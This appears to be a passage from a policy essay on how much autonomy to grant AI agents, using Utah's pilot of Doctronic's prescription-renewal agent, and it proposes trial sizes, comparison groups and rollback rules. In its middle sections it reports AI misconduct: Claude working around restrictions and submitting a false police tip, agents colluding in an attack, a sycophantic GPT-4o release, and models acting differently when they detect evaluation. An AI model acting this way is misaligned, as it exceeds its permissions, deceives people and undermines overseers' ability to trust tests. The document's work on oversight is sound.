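Doctronic's agent has one narrow job. A general-purpose agent may write software, send emails and buy things, so its users need a way to describe how much authority they are giving it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels based on the user's role:

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
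|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user makes the decisions and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent plan and work together |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for the user's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs permission for certain actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone and the user can only watch or stop it |

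The reviewing doctor is roughly an approver in Utah's first stage and closer to an observer in the third, seeing a small part of the work, though the agent must still refer difficult cases. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a developer can restrict a very capable agent to level 2. They suggest that outside bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may work. US bank examiners' November framework similarly bases risk ratings partly on an agent's authority.

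These levels describe who is in control but not what evidence justifies moving up. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) covers more of the process and treats delegation, by a person or another agent, as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work. The framework recommends dividing a task until someone can check each part. It also considers how serious a failure would be and whether anyone could reverse it.

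For example, a company could let an agent draft refunds and check each amount against the original order before any money moves. Checking whether the agent had improved customer relations would be much harder, so the company should give it less freedom with that task. This advice is sensible, but the paper does not test whether organisations that follow it have fewer failures.

### How much autonomy people grant in practice

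Users usually give agents more freedom without waiting for a formal trial. Anthropic (2026) analysed the use of its programming agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with hundreds of sessions did so in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

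Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, but that would still mean 8,000 in every million. The estimate relied on Claude to classify the actions, and the data predate the latest models.

These figures show how trust grows, but not whether it is justified. A programmer may approve fewer steps because the agent has proved reliable, or because reading every request is tedious. Personal experience is a fairly good guide for programmers because tests often reveal a mistake within minutes, but patients have no such test for whether a renewal was safe.

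### Why a score's record is easier to trust

A bail score takes a fixed set of facts and returns a number, so researchers can look up what happened to everyone with a score of 5. Conversations with an agent vary much more, which makes their outcomes harder to compare. A third-party test of Doctronic's system also found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate manipulation, a risk that a score based on official records largely avoids.

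Tests of agents often leave out much of this variety. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, found that most studies of medical agents relied on public datasets, past records, simulations or limited expert evaluation. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) warns that a model can do well on a fixed test of one ability and still fail once it has to use tools or keep long records. Small errors can also add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes completes a 20-step task without an error only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

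Agents also have the advantage of being able to ask questions. A formula cannot account for the broken leg of Meehl's professor unless someone enters it, but an agent can ask whether anything has changed. Utah's pilots try to keep this advantage while limiting the possible results, by letting the agent talk freely but choose only from a fixed list of drugs. The fixed list makes the agent more like a score, so its record is more informative.

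An agent can also cause harm unrelated to its assigned decision. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

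In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, but Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. An agent's task completion rate would not reflect an action like this unless someone was looking for it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found in an August 2026 investigation that supposedly isolated agents had communicated and joined in attacking an outside company, so it may be wrong to assume that agents fail independently.

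Developers may also update an agent several times a year, whereas the US Parole Commission's 1981 score was unchanged when researchers tested it on people released in 1987. Doctronic's plan includes regular updates and training on patients' outcomes. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after finding it overly cautious. That might help patients, but it would make the first stage's results less relevant, because they came from the more cautious version.

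A small update can have effects that tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that results from its standard tests and a trial with some users had looked good, though a few expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

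Unlike a score, an agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell test transcripts from real use. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans and 0.5 for chance. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they knew they were being evaluated. A clean test record may therefore overstate how well an agent will behave in real use. Monitoring real cases reduces this problem, as long as the agent cannot tell which ones people will check.

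Good behaviour in one setting is also limited evidence of good behaviour in another. Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An agent that has safely renewed 10,000 prescriptions may therefore need a new evaluation before it handles insurance claims, even if the underlying model is the same.

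### The case for moving faster

Delay also harms patients, though those harmed are harder to count. Utah's memo cites estimates that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 US deaths and between $100 billion and $300 billion in avoidable costs a year. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Medical Economics (2026) mentions survey data, cited by Doctronic, showing that new patients in major US cities wait an average of about 26 days to see a doctor. An agent can respond in minutes, at night and in several languages.

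Faster renewals would address only part of this problem. People also stop taking medicines because of side effects or because they feel well. Doctronic's other chief executive, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, but that share includes people who cannot afford them.

The agent should still be compared with the service patients actually get. The state points out that a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little review. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval, based on the pharmacy's own records. A patient who cannot get an appointment may have nobody checking for side effects. But pharmacists and doctors often know the patient or can see them in person, so the comparison does not settle whether the agent is safe enough.

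Suppose slow service leaves 10% of patients without their medicine for a time, and an agent cuts this to 2% but raises the share of harmful renewals from 1% to 3%. The agent prevents four gaps in treatment for every harmful renewal it adds, so patients are better off if a harmful renewal is less than four times as bad as a gap.

That ratio depends on the drug. For a hay fever spray, neither error matters much, and the state could reasonably let the agent work alone after a short trial. With a blood thinner, a gap in treatment could lead to a stroke and a wrong renewal to a fatal bleed, so the state needs better evidence on both errors. Keeping every drug in the first stage until the riskiest ones are ready would delay help for patients who face little danger.

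Some opposition may also reflect doctors' financial interests. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license medical AI, attributes it mainly to economic fears. But Doctronic has a financial interest in expanding, so the dispute has to be settled with data rather than by comparing motives.

### Rules for a stage

Each stage should cover only cases similar enough that an agent's performance on some is evidence of how it will perform on the others. For prescription renewals, that means a separate stage for each group of drugs with similar dangers, with 250 patients in each group instead of 250 overall. A new use should also start again at the first stage. Louisiana did not do this when it began using TIGER, a score for choosing prison programmes, to bar prisoners from parole hearings.

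Each stage also needs a comparison group. Utah could randomly assign eligible patients who agree to take part either to the agent or to a fast renewal service run by people. Without a comparison group, the state cannot tell whether patients do well because of the agent or because healthier people choose to use it, as the state acknowledges in its memo. In the first stage, doctors could assess some patients without seeing the agent's conclusion, much as radiologists in the AITIC trial read every scan in the standard way.

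The same comparison would help set a pass mark. The agreement with Doctronic lists what to measure but sets no minimum. For Legion, a company with a similar pilot for psychiatric drugs, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fail that standard. But according to the state's slides, doctors agree with Doctronic's agent about as often as they agree with each other. If so, a human doctor might fail too. A company could also meet the standard by choosing reviewers who approve almost everything. A better rule would require that independent doctors disagree with the agent no more often than with another doctor, within a margin set in advance.

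Agreement is a reasonable measure for the first stage because it is available immediately. Before the agent can work alone, the state should also measure patient outcomes, such as serious side effects and gaps in treatment over the next 90 days. It could collect these from pharmacy and hospital records, so that the results do not depend on patients reporting problems to the company.

The number of patients should follow from the outcome. Suppose 0.5% of patients suffer serious harm within 90 days when doctors renew their drugs, and the state would accept an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points. If the agent is in fact as safe as the doctors, a trial with an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority would need about

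*n* = 2 × 0.005 × 0.995 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.005² ≈ 3,100

patients in each group. Utah's first two stages have 1,250 patients in total. By the rule of three, even a perfect record over those patients would leave a possible harm rate of 0.24%, and it could not show how the agent compared with doctors. For low-risk drugs, the state could accept a wider margin and a smaller trial.

The agent should also lose authority automatically if its results get worse. Utah can end the pilot at any time, but the agreement specifies no error rate at which doctors would go back to reviewing every renewal. Suppose doctors check 100 random renewals a month and normally question three. A rule that restores full review when they question eight or more would cause a false alarm in about 1% of months. If the true rate tripled to 9%, the rule would restore full review in any given month about two-thirds of the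 time. If the rate doubled to 6%, it would do so only about a quarter of the time, so the state would also need to look at totals over several months. A single serious injury that doctors trace to the agent should trigger a review at once.

Finally, the agreement should define what counts as a new version, including changes to the model, its instructions, the drug list and the threshold for passing a case to a doctor. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes after approval that receive less scrutiny than the original system did.

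Researchers can test a new version of a score fairly easily by applying it to old records. This works less well for an agent, because a new version may ask different questions, and the old transcripts do not contain patients' answers to them. Replaying old cases can still catch obvious mistakes after a small change, such as a correction to one drug's instructions. After a change to the underlying model, doctors should go back to approving renewals in advance until they have checked a new sample. The developer should also compare each version with the first approved one, as in the earlier mammography example.
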